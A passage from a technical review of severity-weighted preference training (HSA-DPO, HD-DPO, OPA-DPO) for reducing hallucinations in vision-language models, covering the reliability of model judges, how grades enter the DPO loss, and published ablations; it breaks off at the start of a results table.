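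In a pilot study of 100 answers, the judges caught every answer that a human rater considered severe, but with many false alarms. The published rates imply that the judges gave 2.5 or more to 11 answers and that the rater agreed about two of them, so the perfect detection rate at this level rests on two answers. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician lowered four of the seven "critical" grades on which two models had agreed, which suggests the same tendency to overrate severity.

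### Why model rankings can agree when single grades do not

Wang used the grades mainly to compare models. For this purpose Wang borrowed a slope, $b$, from earthquake statistics, where it describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as their magnitude rises. A model with a low $b$ makes a relatively large share of grave errors. The formula is

$$b = \frac{\log_{10} e}{\bar m - m_{\min} + \delta/2}$$

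where $m_{\min}$ is a cut-off, $\bar m$ is the average of the grades at or above it, and $\delta$ is the distance between levels (0.5). Across 15 models, the slopes from human grades and those from judges' grades had a rank correlation of 0.89.

A ranking of models by average severity grade can be accurate even when single grades are poor, because averaging over many answers removes most of the random error. If a judge's random error is typically 0.8 points on one answer, the error in the average over 400 answers is typically 0.8/√400, or 0.04 points. A judge who is too harsh on every model by the same amount does not change the ranking either.

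The correlation of 0.89 is nevertheless surprisingly high. The experts graded only about 35 answers per model, and by Wang's formula, a slope of 1.0 estimated from 35 answers has a standard error of at least 0.18. The human slopes ranged only from 0.72 to 1.27, so chance could account for much of the difference between models. The argument about averages still holds, but this correlation supports it only weakly.

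Training uses the grades differently. In HSA-DPO, each preference pair enters the loss with the severity score of its own rejected response, and no average over hundreds of responses corrects a mistake in that score. Take two five-sentence responses with one error each. One invents a man, which deserves a 3 on HSA-DPO's scale, and the other gives a bicycle the wrong colour, which deserves a 1:

| Grades | Score for the invented man | Score for the wrong colour | Ratio |
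|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 3/5 = 0.6 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 3 to 1 |
| Man one level too low | 2/5 = 0.4 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 2 to 1 |
| Colour one level too high | 3/5 = 0.6 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Both mistakes | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 1 to 1 |

A one-level grading error doubles the multiplier for the wrong colour, and two such errors remove the difference the method was supposed to add. HD-DPO is about as sensitive, since a single change in the model's answers can double a sentence's score.

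Some of these mistakes cancel out over a whole dataset. If it contains a thousand wrong colours and the judge is too harsh as often as too lenient, wrong colours get the right weight on average. But mistakes can't balance at the ends of the scale, because a judge can only grade a clean sentence too high and a major error too low. This shrinks the average difference between the grades for trivial and serious errors. If a judge consistently misgrades one kind of error, that kind gets the wrong weight however large the dataset is.

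### The coarsening test

Wang also tested whether the scale needs all nine levels by merging them into seven, then five, and recomputing the slopes. Wang had specified in advance that the new ranking of the models should correlate above 0.85 with the original. The correlation was 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five, so Wang concluded that users of the scale must keep all nine.

This result may reveal more about the slope than about the grades. Wang's procedure chooses a separate cut-off for each model, and merging levels changes which cut-offs are available. The slope is very sensitive to this choice. SEED-OSS-36B had the lowest slope of all 21 models (0.574) after the first 4,000 questions, when its cut-off was 0.5, but only the fifth lowest (0.904) after all 10,000, when its cut-off was 2.5. The correlation between model size and slope was −0.56 with separate cut-offs and +0.84 with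 a common cut-off of 1.5. Since the slope can change this much while the scale stays the same, it would probably change a lot on a coarser scale too. A simpler measure, such as a model's average severity, might have changed little.

In the pilot study, the human rater reliably distinguished only six of the nine levels, and both the rater and the judges used most of the half-point levels less often than the whole-point levels. Merging two levels that a judge cannot tell apart loses little information about a single answer.

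Wang trained no models, so the test cannot show whether fine grades make a better training signal than coarse ones. It measures how well the grades separate 21 models, whereas preference training needs grades that correctly rank one model's responses. A scale that is good at one of these tasks may be bad at the other.

*ERRORQUAKE* is also a preprint by a single author. Its results met three of the eight criteria that Wang registered in advance, missed four, and contradicted the other, a prediction that model size and slope would be unrelated. The text describes the pool of judges as eight models in one place and 22 in another. Its main comparison of models relies on "human-consensus" grades for 186,521 answers, but the paper doesn't explain how three experts who graded 519 answers could have produced them. The agreement figures and the audit don't depend on those grades, but they need replication.

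### What the training papers checked

The papers that train on severity grades could have avoided much of this uncertainty by comparing their own grades with human ones. Xiao and colleagues tested their detector on 150 human-labelled segments of text about 54 images. It correctly judged whether a segment contained a hallucination in 87.3 per cent of cases. They also reported 74.3 per cent accuracy on a finer classification, but the supplement shows that this figure refers to the type of hallucination rather than its severity, for which it gives no accuracy.

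The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts behind these results, including those for GPT-4V, which Xiao and colleagues tested with two examples in its prompt:

| What the segment contained | Segments | Detector correct | GPT-4V correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object error | 40 | 37 | 19 |
| Attribute error | 22 | 7 | 12 |
| Relationship error | 19 | 9 | 15 |
| No error | 69 | 59 | 15 |

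The detector's column adds up to 112 of 150, or 74.7 per cent, so one of the published figures must be slightly off. The detector correctly identified nearly all object errors but only about a third of attribute errors. The example in Xiao and colleagues' prompt grades a wrong colour as minor on the grounds that colours matter less than the presence of objects, so a detector that mistakes an attribute error for an object error may also grade it too severely.

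Xiao and colleagues used the same 150 segments to choose the detector's base model and its ratio of clean to faulty training sentences, which probably makes the 87.3 per cent figure too high. The effect seems small, since the detector classified 86.9 per cent of segments correctly on MHaluBench, a separate public benchmark.

GPT-4V's results are more worrying because it flagged 54 of the 69 clean segments as hallucinations, even with the best of the many prompts that Xiao and colleagues tried. HD-DPO relies on GPT-4V to find errors, and Xu and colleagues reported 93.5 per cent accuracy for detection and correction, which looks much better. But the two tests used different prompts, and GPT-4V could reach that accuracy while wrongly flagging a large share of clean sentences if the test included few of them. Neither result concerns severity, and Xu and colleagues report no comparison of their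 severity scores with human judgements.

A similar gap appears outside the study of factual errors. *MHSafeEval* (2026) has a model grade the harm in mental-health conversations from 1 to 5. Two annotators labelled 100 conversations to validate the grades, and the comparison counted every grade of 2 or more as "harmful". Even then, kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. *MHSafeEval* concludes that its severity rubric captures clinically meaningful distinctions, but this test cannot show whether the model can separate a 2 from a 5.

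Properly checking the severity grades would cost about 300 dollars if two people each graded the same 500 responses at the 30 cents per response that Xiao and colleagues reported for human annotators. Their agreement with each other would show how well people can apply the scale. Comparing their grades with the judge's would then show whether the training grades match the scale's definitions.

### Biases of model judges

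Research on model judges in other tasks suggests that such a check might find that models and people disagree about which errors are serious. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared human and model ratings of the same 64 items, which contained deliberate errors. When raters could see the image, human ratings of wrong colours differed by 20 points from those of the baseline type of error, and ratings of wrong genders differed by 28 points in the same direction. For GPT-4o, the colour effect was 2 points in the opposite direction, which could be due to chance, and the gender effect was 9 points in the same direction as the human one. Another model, Doubao, had effects of 10 and 14 points, in the same direction as people's but half as large. A judge like GPT-4o would thus treat colour errors and baseline errors as equally serious, although people see a clear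 difference, and the training loss would not reflect that difference.

Judges also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which model judges' scores clustered around the middle, and investigates the same tendency in clinical scoring. In the extreme case, a judge using HSA-DPO's scale would call every hallucination moderate. Each response's score would then be twice its share of faulty sentences, and the grades would add nothing to a count of errors. The order of the levels in the rubric and the labels for the scores can also change a judge's scores, so two teams with the same definitions of minor, moderate and major may still get different grades.

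The range of the scale also affects how closely human and model scores agree. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. The ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment did not vary how finely they could grade and is not evidence for a scale with few grades over one with many.

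Agreement on some tasks is also weaker than the overall figures. Pooling items from six benchmarks increases the real differences between items, which raises the ICC. The benchmark closest to factual errors is TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On its 25 items, agreement between people and models was 0.565, 0.404 and 0.476 on the three scales. Li and colleagues also report agreement among the six models on the 0-to-5 scale. The models' combined reliability on TruthfulQA was 0.82, which by the ICC formula corresponds to about 0.43 for a single model, not far from Wang's 0.374. The sample is small, but the result suggests that Wang's low figure is not peculiar to *ERRORQUAKE*.

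### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to average several judges, which reduces random error, as in Wang's data, but helps less when the judges share a bias. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared model judges with three human examiners on 15 essay scores from the Thai bar exam. The examiners disagreed sharply on three of the scores. On those three, sixteen models from several companies, large and small, leaned towards the same two examiners. Only one model leaned towards the third examiner, and it did so inconsistently. The majority may have been right, and three scores are a very small sample. Still, the sixteen models provide much less information than sixteen independent judges would, and averaging their scores would not remove any mistake they share.

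A cheaper remedy uses information that a single judge already provides. Before a judge writes a grade, it assigns a probability to each possible grade, and the usual practice is to keep only the most likely one or to draw one at random. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) discusses taking the mean of this distribution instead. *TrustJudge* (2025) gives the reason: two quite different distributions can have the same most likely grade. Two sentences on HSA-DPO's scale illustrate this:

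| Sentence | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | Most likely grade | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.45 |

The usual practice of taking the most likely grade treats errors A and B as equally severe, while the expected grade makes B more than twice as severe as A. Using the expected grade also reduces the effect of grading mistakes of one level. If the judge's probabilities for B shift slightly, the most likely grade can rise from 1 to 2 while the expected grade barely changes. HSA-DPO's detector is an open model that its users run themselves, so they could read these probabilities with almost no extra computation.

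Expected grades still lose some information. A sentence that the judge rates as equally likely to be clean or moderately wrong gets the same expected grade as one it rates as certainly a minor error. Expected grades also don't correct a judge that assigns high probability to the wrong grade. For that, developers need a sample of human grades to recalibrate the scale. Wang's audit allows a rough recalibration. If the over-graded answers deserved 0.25 on average and the debatable ones 1.4, then the answers that the judges graded 2.0 deserved about 1.3 on average, and a training method could use 1.3 instead.

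## How a grade enters the loss

A severity grade for each rejected response can enter the DPO loss in four ways. It can multiply the loss of the whole pair, multiply only the rejected response's log-ratio, set a margin that the preference gap has to exceed, or weight individual sentences or tokens. All four are meant to focus training on the worst errors, but they change the model in different ways, and one can have the opposite effect late in training.

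Write $a$ for the chosen response's log-ratio and $b$ for the rejected response's, so that the preference gap $\Delta$ is $a - b$.

The push on a response is the number that multiplies its gradient in a training step. In plain DPO, the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the rejected one both equal $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is $0.5\beta$ at the start of training. The examples below use $\beta = 0.1$, as do OPA-DPO and the experiments by Alqahtani and colleagues, so both pushes start at 0.05 in plain DPO.

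### Pair weights

A pair weight $w$ multiplies the loss of one preference pair, and therefore its whole gradient:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w \log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,w\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

A pair with a weight of 3 contributes as much to the total loss as three copies of the same pair. The weight scales the push towards the chosen response and the push away from the rejected one by the same factor, so the balance between them does not change. DPO's derivation still holds because the weight is outside the logarithm and is not part of either reward.

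Pair weights matter only because pairs compete for limited model capacity and training time. If both were unlimited, the model could reduce every pair's loss to almost zero, and the weights would make little difference. In a short training run, heavier pairs have more influence on the direction of each step. The method works equally well for weights that have nothing to do with harm. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) assigns weights from 0.3 to 1.0 to pairs built from the failed runs of AI agents, giving worse failures lower weights because badly flawed runs make unreliable training data.

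### The rejected-term multiplier

HSA-DPO and HD-DPO do not weight the whole pair. Xiao and colleagues multiply only the rejected response's log-ratio by its severity score $S$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a - S\,b)\big)$$

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(a - S\,b)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - S\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

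Xu and colleagues use the same formula with their own score. Alqahtani and colleagues, who followed the released HSA-DPO training path, describe it the same way and point out that it does not multiply the whole example's loss.

At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, so the push on the chosen response is $0.5\beta$ and the push on the rejected response is $0.5\beta S$. A rejected response with a higher score therefore gets a stronger push, as Xiao and colleagues intended, but any score below 1 makes the push weaker than in plain DPO. On their scale, a five-sentence response with one major error scores 0.6, so with $\beta = 0.1$ its push is 0.03 instead of 0.05. Under HD-DPO, the lowest possible score is 0.5, which halves the push.

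A score of zero removes the rejected response from the loss, leaving $-\log \sigma(\beta a)$. Minimising this term only raises the probability of the chosen response. Yang and colleagues add the same term to the OPA-DPO loss as an anchor. They had found that DPO can make even the chosen response less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, and that this made the model worse. Low scores in HSA-DPO may therefore also help keep the chosen response from becoming less likely, a benefit unrelated to severity.

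Once training has begun, $S$ affects the gradient in a second way, because it also appears inside the logistic function. Suppose the chosen response's log-ratio has risen to +2 and the rejected response's has fallen to −4:

| $S$ | $a - S\,b$ | $\sigma(-\beta(a - S\,b))$ | Push on the chosen response | Push on the rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.450 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 0.373 | 0.037 | 0.030 |
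| 1 (plain DPO) | 6.0 | 0.354 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 0.269 | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 0.198 | 0.020 | 0.059 |

Doubling the score from 1 to 2 raises the push on the rejected response by only about half and reduces the push on the chosen response by a quarter. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 10 per cent to the push on the rejected response. A higher score makes $a - S\,b$ larger, as if the pair were better separated than it is, which weakens the push on the chosen response and offsets part of the increase on the rejected one.

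Later in training this effect can dominate, so that the most severe response gets the weakest push. If the rejected response's log-ratio has fallen to −20 while the chosen response's is still +2, the push on the rejected response is 0.011 for $S = 0.8$, 0.010 for $S = 1$ and 0.003 for $S = 2$. A log-ratio of −20 is not extreme, since for a 100-token response it means that each token has become about 18 per cent less likely on average.

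The same effect appears in how far the rejected response's probability must fall before training mostly stops lowering it. If the chosen response's log-ratio stays at zero, the logistic factor in plain DPO drops to 0.1 when the rejected response's log-ratio reaches about −22. The corresponding log-ratio is about −27 with $S = 0.8$ and −11 with $S = 2$. The multiplier thus reduces a severe response's probability quickly but stops early. In a short run with a low learning rate, the log-ratios may never move far enough for the order to reverse. In a longer run, severe responses could end up less suppressed than mild ones.

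### Words that both responses share

The multiplier has another side effect when the chosen response is a corrected copy of the rejected one. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and each token's probability depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it. The two sums therefore have identical terms up to the first token where the responses differ. In plain DPO these terms cancel, so training acts only on the tokens from that point on. With a multiplier, a share of $1 - S$ of the identical terms remains, so training also acts on the shared opening.

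In the beach example, the original description begins "A dog sits beside a red bicycle", and the corrected one begins "A dog sits beside a green bicycle". At the start of training, the net push per token is as follows, where a plus sign means that the word becomes more likely:

| $S$ | "A dog sits beside a" | "green" | "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.04 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| 1 (plain DPO) | 0 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
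| 3 | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.15 |

With a score of 3, training makes the model less likely to mention the dog, even though the dog is there. The push against the opening that both descriptions share is twice as strong as the push towards "green". With a score of 0.2, training makes the whole corrected description more likely, much as ordinary fine-tuning would, but it barely discourages the wrong colour.

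After the first edit, the two responses no longer have the same preceding words, so identical sentences cancel only approximately, even in plain DPO. Scores above 1 still tend to push down true text that appears in both responses, and scores below 1 tend to push it up. This especially affects HD-DPO's pairs, because GPT-4V corrects the responses with as few edits as possible, leaving most of the text shared.

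The distribution of scores could affect coverage. A model trained on many pairs with scores above 1 may make fewer true statements as well as fewer false ones, while a model trained mostly on scores below 1 may keep more detail. Either change would alter the benchmark results even if the grades were random.

### Why the multiplier is a heuristic

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ in DPO's reward also fails to cancel, because the loss no longer subtracts one whole reward from the other. Xiao and colleagues describe their change as assigning the severity score to DPO's implicit reward. If the rejected response's reward really is multiplied by $S$, the published equation does not follow:

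$$r(x,y_w) - S\,r(x,y_l) = \beta\,(a - S\,b) + (1 - S)\,\beta \log Z(x)$$

The second term on the right is zero when $S = 1$ and remains for any other score, but the HSA-DPO loss omits it. The loss is therefore not the Bradley–Terry likelihood of DPO's reward, and the proof that DPO optimises the original objective does not carry over. The same is true of HD-DPO.

The missing term can be larger in magnitude than the term the loss keeps. The original objective is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and inserting the optimal model into it shows that $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the highest value it can reach on prompt $x$. If this value were 2 for some prompt and the rejected response had a score of 2, the missing term would be −2. In the worked example above, the term that the loss keeps is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$.

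Adding a constant to the rewards so that $\log Z(x)$ becomes zero removes the leftover term for every $S$. The Bradley–Terry model allows this because adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change its predictions. But this doesn't solve the problem, because when $S$ differs from 1, the constant affects the predicted preferences. Take two equally good responses and a score of 2. If both rewards are 1, the formula gives the chosen response a probability of $\sigma(1 - 2)$, or 0.27. If both rewards are −1, it gives 0.73. The Bradley–Terry model gives 0.5 in both cases, as it should for equally good responses.

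DPO's theoretical justification does not apply to HSA-DPO and HD-DPO, so the case for them has to come from experiments. The multiplier may still work well, since many useful training losses lack a derivation like DPO's.

Multiplying both log-ratios by $S$ would restore the cancellation. The loss would become $-\log \sigma(\beta S \Delta)$, which is plain DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each pair, and any opening text the two responses share would cancel too. The released HSA-DPO code may already allow this, since Alqahtani and colleagues mention that they switched off the weighting of the chosen response in their run. However, the gradient for a severe pair would still fade at a smaller gap $\Delta$ than for a mild one, because its effective $\beta$ is larger.

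HD-DPO also uses its severity score outside the loss. Before training on an image, Xu and colleagues use GLIP, a model that finds objects from a text description, to locate the regions that correspond to the corrected sentences in the chosen response. The image encoder then gives these regions extra attention in proportion to the response's score. Comparing the full method with plain DPO therefore tests both uses of the score at once.

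### Margins

A margin $m$ is an amount that the loss subtracts from the preference gap:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta - m)\big)$$

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta - m)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

A margin of 10 subtracts 10 from the model's gap between the two responses when the loss is computed, so training keeps pushing them apart for longer. For example, a pair with a margin of 10 and a gap of 10 has the same loss as an ordinary pair with no margin and a gap of 0.

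Offset DPO, a general method for preference training, sets the margin according to how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. Alqahtani and colleagues set it according to the severity of the rejected response's errors. They limit the score to the range from 0 to 3, divide it by 3, and multiply the result by a constant $\lambda$:

$$m = \lambda \cdot \frac{\min(\max(S, 0),\, 3)}{3}$$

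With $\lambda = 0$, the loss is plain DPO. Alqahtani and colleagues subtract the margin before multiplying by $\beta$, whereas offset DPO subtracts it afterwards. When $\beta$ is 0.1, an offset of 1 in offset DPO equals a margin of 10 in their method, so the same number can have very different effects in the two methods.

Margins avoid both cancellation problems because they leave the two log-ratios with equal weight, so $Z(x)$ and the shared opening cancel as they do in plain DPO. The loss also has a sensible interpretation in terms of preferences. If a labeller perceives the true difference in reward between two responses plus logistic noise, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, then $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \beta m)$ is the probability that the labeller finds the chosen response better by at least $\beta m$. A severity grade can set that threshold, but the developer still has to decide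 how large it should be, in units of reward, for a major error.

A margin changes the push most, in relative terms, once the model has begun to separate the responses. The following table shows the push on the rejected response at the three points of training used above. The severe pair has a weight of 2, a multiplier of 2 or a margin of 10:

| Form | Start ($a = 0$, $b = 0$) | Later ($a = 2$, $b = -4$) | Much later ($a = 2$, $b = -20$) |
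|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| Pair weight of 2 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.020 |
| Multiplier of 2 | 0.100 | 0.054 | 0.003 |
| Margin of 10 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.023 |

The pair weight doubles the push throughout. The multiplier doubles it at first but later reduces it to less than a third of plain DPO's. The margin increases the push by 46 per cent at the start and more than doubles it in the last column. As the gap grows further, the ratio of the push with a margin to the push without one approaches $e^{\beta m}$, which is about 2.7 here.

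This persistence could be useful for corrected responses that the model would rarely write on its own. According to Yang and colleagues, the log-ratios of such responses rise quickly and stop the push before the responses become likely. In a 100-token response, an average rise of only 0.2 in log-probability per token gives a log-ratio of 20, which cuts the logistic factor from 0.5 to 0.12 even if the log-probability of the rejected response has not changed. Yang and colleagues found that DPO alone hardly changed the average log-probability per token of 200 heavily revised responses. A large margin would make the push last longer. A pair weight would multiply a factor that is already small, and a multiplier above 1 would shrink that factor further once the rejected response had become less likely.

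### Sentence and token weights

The fourth form changes how the loss adds up the tokens within a response. RLHF-V was an early example. Yu and colleagues replaced a response's log-probability with a weighted average over its unchanged tokens $U$ and its corrected tokens $C$:

$$\log \pi^{\text{w}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in U} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in C} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma\,|C|$$

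The rest of the loss is the same as in DPO. If a response has 80 unchanged and 20 corrected tokens, the corrected ones account for 20 per cent of the weight when $\gamma$ is 1 and 56 per cent when $\gamma$ is 5. Dividing by $N$ prevents long or heavily corrected responses from having larger totals. It also makes the log-ratio an average per token instead of a sum, so $\beta$ values are not comparable with those in the other losses.

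RLHF-V's $\gamma$ is the same for all errors, but a severity grade can take its place. OPA-DPO does this with a weight $W_i$ for each token, which depends on the score of the token's sentence:

$$\log \pi^{\text{w}}(y \mid x) = \sum_{i} W_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

If $\Delta_W$ is the preference gap computed from these weighted log-probabilities, the gradient is

$$-\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_W)\Big(\sum_{i} W_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,i} \mid x, y_{w,<i}) - \sum_{j} W_j\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,j} \mid x, y_{l,<j})\Big)$$

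Because each token has its own weight, this is the only one of the four forms that can treat a trivial error and a grave error in the same response differently. However, it also breaks DPO's derivation. DPO's reward depends on the log-probability of the whole response, which is the unweighted sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A weighted sum does not correspond to that reward unless all the weights are equal.

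Yang and colleagues chose weights that rise with a sentence's accuracy. With these weights, the push per token at the start of training is 0.125 in a flawless sentence, 0.10 in one with a minor error, 0.075 in one with a major error and 0.05 in one that is totally wrong.

In practice, the weights affect the gradient less than their values suggest. GPT-4V leaves flawless sentences unchanged, so they appear in both the original and the revised response. If each sentence has the same weight in both, its two contributions to the gradient cancel exactly before the first edit and roughly after it. The weight of 2.5 on flawless sentences therefore has little effect. The weights still matter among the faulty sentences, where one that needs a small repair is weighted twice as heavily as one that is totally wrong.

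The severity weights also apply to only one of the six terms in the OPA-DPO loss, the comparison between the revised and the original response. They do not apply to the comparison between the reference answer and the original response, the two terms that compare intact and masked images, or the two anchors. Even a correct mapping might therefore have had only a modest effect on the final model.

### Normalising the weights

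A comparison between graded and ungraded training is fair only if the grades do not change the average strength of training. Suppose half of the pairs have minor errors, 30 per cent moderate and 20 per cent major, and a developer weights them 1, 2 and 3. The average weight is 1.7. Under ordinary gradient descent, training with these weights is identical to training with weights of 0.59, 1.18 and 1.76, which average 1, at a learning rate 1.7 times as high. If the weighted model hallucinates less than one trained with plain DPO, the higher effective learning rate may be the whole reason.

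Dividing every weight by the average weight in the training set keeps the weights from changing the overall scale of the loss. This matters less with Adam-type optimisers, which developers normally use for language models, because they divide each update by the recent size of the gradients and so remove most of the effect of a constant factor. The scale still matters if the loss has other terms with fixed weights, such as an anchor or a language-modelling term, because doubling the pair weights halves the relative importance of those terms.

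When the score multiplies only the rejected term, Adam does not correct for the average score. If that average is 0.5, the loss at the start of training pushes rejected responses down half as hard on average as plain DPO does, but pushes chosen responses up at full strength. Changing plain DPO's learning rate cannot reproduce this imbalance. A model trained this way may therefore differ from a plain DPO model because rejected responses are pushed down less, and the differences between grades may contribute nothing. Dividing each score by the average makes the average push on rejected responses equal to plain DPO's at the start, but not later in training.

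Unnormalised token weights act like a higher $\beta$. If every token had a weight of 2, OPA-DPO's weighted term would be the same as DPO with $\beta = 0.2$. A response whose five equally long sentences score 1, 3, 4, 4 and 4 has an average weight of 2.1. The weighted term's gradient therefore starts larger but fades at a smaller gap. RLHF-V avoids this by dividing by $N$.

Any positive margin makes training push the two responses in a pair apart for longer, so graded margins have no neutral average. The appropriate control gives every pair the same margin, equal to the average of the graded margins.

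A more general control, which works for all four forms, is to keep the same set of grades but assign them to the pairs at random. For sentence weights, the developer must shuffle grades only among the faulty sentences, so that the labels still mark where the errors are. The shuffled run has the same average and spread of weights as the real one, but its grades contain no information about severity. If the model trained on real grades outperforms the one trained on shuffled grades by more than repeated runs differ from each other, the information in the grades has helped.

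### What a wrong grade does

Judges make many grading mistakes, so the forms also need comparing by how much damage a mistake does. Take the earlier example in which the judge grades a wrong colour 2 instead of 1, so that a five-sentence response scores 0.4 instead of 0.2. The margin in this example uses $\lambda = 10$, which is far larger than the value Alqahtani and colleagues chose, and the sentence weight equals the grade:

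| Form | Push at the start with the right grade | Push with the wrong grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pair weight | 0.010 on both responses | 0.020 on both responses |
| Rejected-term multiplier | 0.010 on the rejected response, 0.050 on the chosen one | 0.020 on the rejected response, 0.050 on the chosen one |
| Margin | 0.052 on both responses | 0.053 on both responses |
| Sentence weight | 0.050 per token in the faulty sentence | 0.100 per token in the faulty sentence |

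The margin is insensitive to wrong grades and almost as insensitive to correct ones. It looks by far the most robust form because the mistake changes the push by only 3 per cent. But if the error had been a major one, the response would have scored 0.6 and the push would have been 0.055, only 6 per cent more than for the wrong colour. Under the pair weight, the major error would get three times the push. Raising $\lambda$ makes the margin more sensitive to both correct and wrong grades.

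The main advantage of a margin is that it limits a grade's effect. The logistic factor cannot exceed 1, so even a very high grade can at most double the gradient weight that plain DPO gives a pair at the start of training. A pair weight has no such limit, so a few pairs with inflated grades can dominate a batch unless the developer caps the weights.

In the implementation by Alqahtani and colleagues, a response without numeric grades gets a score of 0, and the effect depends on how the score enters the loss. With a margin, the pair trains as in plain DPO. With a pair weight proportional to the score, the pair drops out of training. With the multiplier, the model still learns to write the chosen response but no longer learns to avoid the rejected one, which is odd because a missing grade only means that the severity is unknown.

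A consistently harsh judge affects each form differently. If all the judge's grades are 30 per cent too high, normalised pair weights and multipliers do not change. If the judge adds one level to every grade, so that minor, moderate and major errors get 2, 3 and 4, the ratio between the weights for major and minor errors shrinks from 3 to 2. The differences between margins stay the same, provided the scale is not capped, but every pair's margin grows by the same amount. The over-grading in Wang's audit was less regular than either of these, and no rescaling can fix that.

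The worst mistake is a false alarm, because the preference pair is then wrong and training makes a true response less likely. A grade that becomes a pair weight of 3 triples the harm, and one that becomes a margin makes it last longer. In HD-DPO, a lone false alarm scores at least 1.5 if the model interprets the image correctly, so training starts with at least 1.5 times plain DPO's push against the model's own true description. Sentence weights limit the extra push to the flagged sentence and its replacement, so they are the safest form when the judge often raises false alarms.

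## Ablations in the papers that proposed severity weighting

An ablation removes one component of a method and keeps the rest. To test whether severity grades improve training, researchers can train the same model on the same preference pairs with and without the grades. Xiao and colleagues did this for HSA-DPO, and Xu and colleagues did it for HD-DPO. Both found fewer hallucinations with the grades, but other parts of the methods had much larger effects. Yang and colleagues did not test OPA-DPO with only its severity weights removed.

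### Adding grades to the loss

Xiao and colleagues trained two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, once with plain DPO and once with HSA-DPO:

| Score | LLaVA-1.5, DPO | LLaVA-1.5, HSA-DPO | Qwen-VL, DPO | Qwen-VL, HSA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench CHAIRs | 6.7 | 5.3 | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| Object HalBench CHAIRi | 3.6 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| AMBER CHAIR | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| AMBER Hal | 15.5 | 13.4 | 19.7 | 19.0 |
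| AMBER Cog | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| AMBER Cover (higher is better) | 47.8 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 52.4 |
| MMHal-Bench score (higher is better) | 2.58 | 2.61 | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| LLaVA-Bench (higher is better) | 79.3 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| POPE F1, adversarial (higher is better) | 84.5 | 84.9 | 82.6 | 82.9 |

HSA-DPO did better with both models on every score except coverage, which fell by less than a point. GPT-4V also rated the severity of the LLaVA-1.5 model's hallucinations from 0 to 3, and the mean rating fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Several of these scores come from the same responses, so they are not independent tests. Still, the similar results with two base models are the paper's best evidence that the grades help.

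LLaVA-Bench measures general helpfulness. Xiao and colleagues report that HSA-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 72.5 to 80.5, and conclude that it did not damage the model's other abilities. Yang and colleagues also report 80.5 for HSA-DPO but 82.9 for the untrained model, so whether the whole method helps or slightly harms the model depends on which baseline you use. The grades themselves did no visible harm, since plain DPO scored lower, at 79.3.

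The abstract of the HSA-DPO paper contains an error. It gives reductions of 76.3 per cent in CHAIRs and 36.1 per cent in AMBER's hallucination rate compared with the base model. But for LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRs fell from 46.3 to 5.3 and the hallucination rate from 36.4 to 13.4, which are reductions of 88.6 and 63.2 per cent. The reductions for Qwen-VL, 69.4 and 38.7 per cent, don't match the abstract either. Xiao and colleagues gave the same two percentages in their first preprint and in the published conference version. The mistake makes the method look worse than it is, and anyone who quotes the results should take them from the table.

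Xu and colleagues built up HD-DPO one step at a time on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Training | CHAIRs | AMBER CHAIR | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
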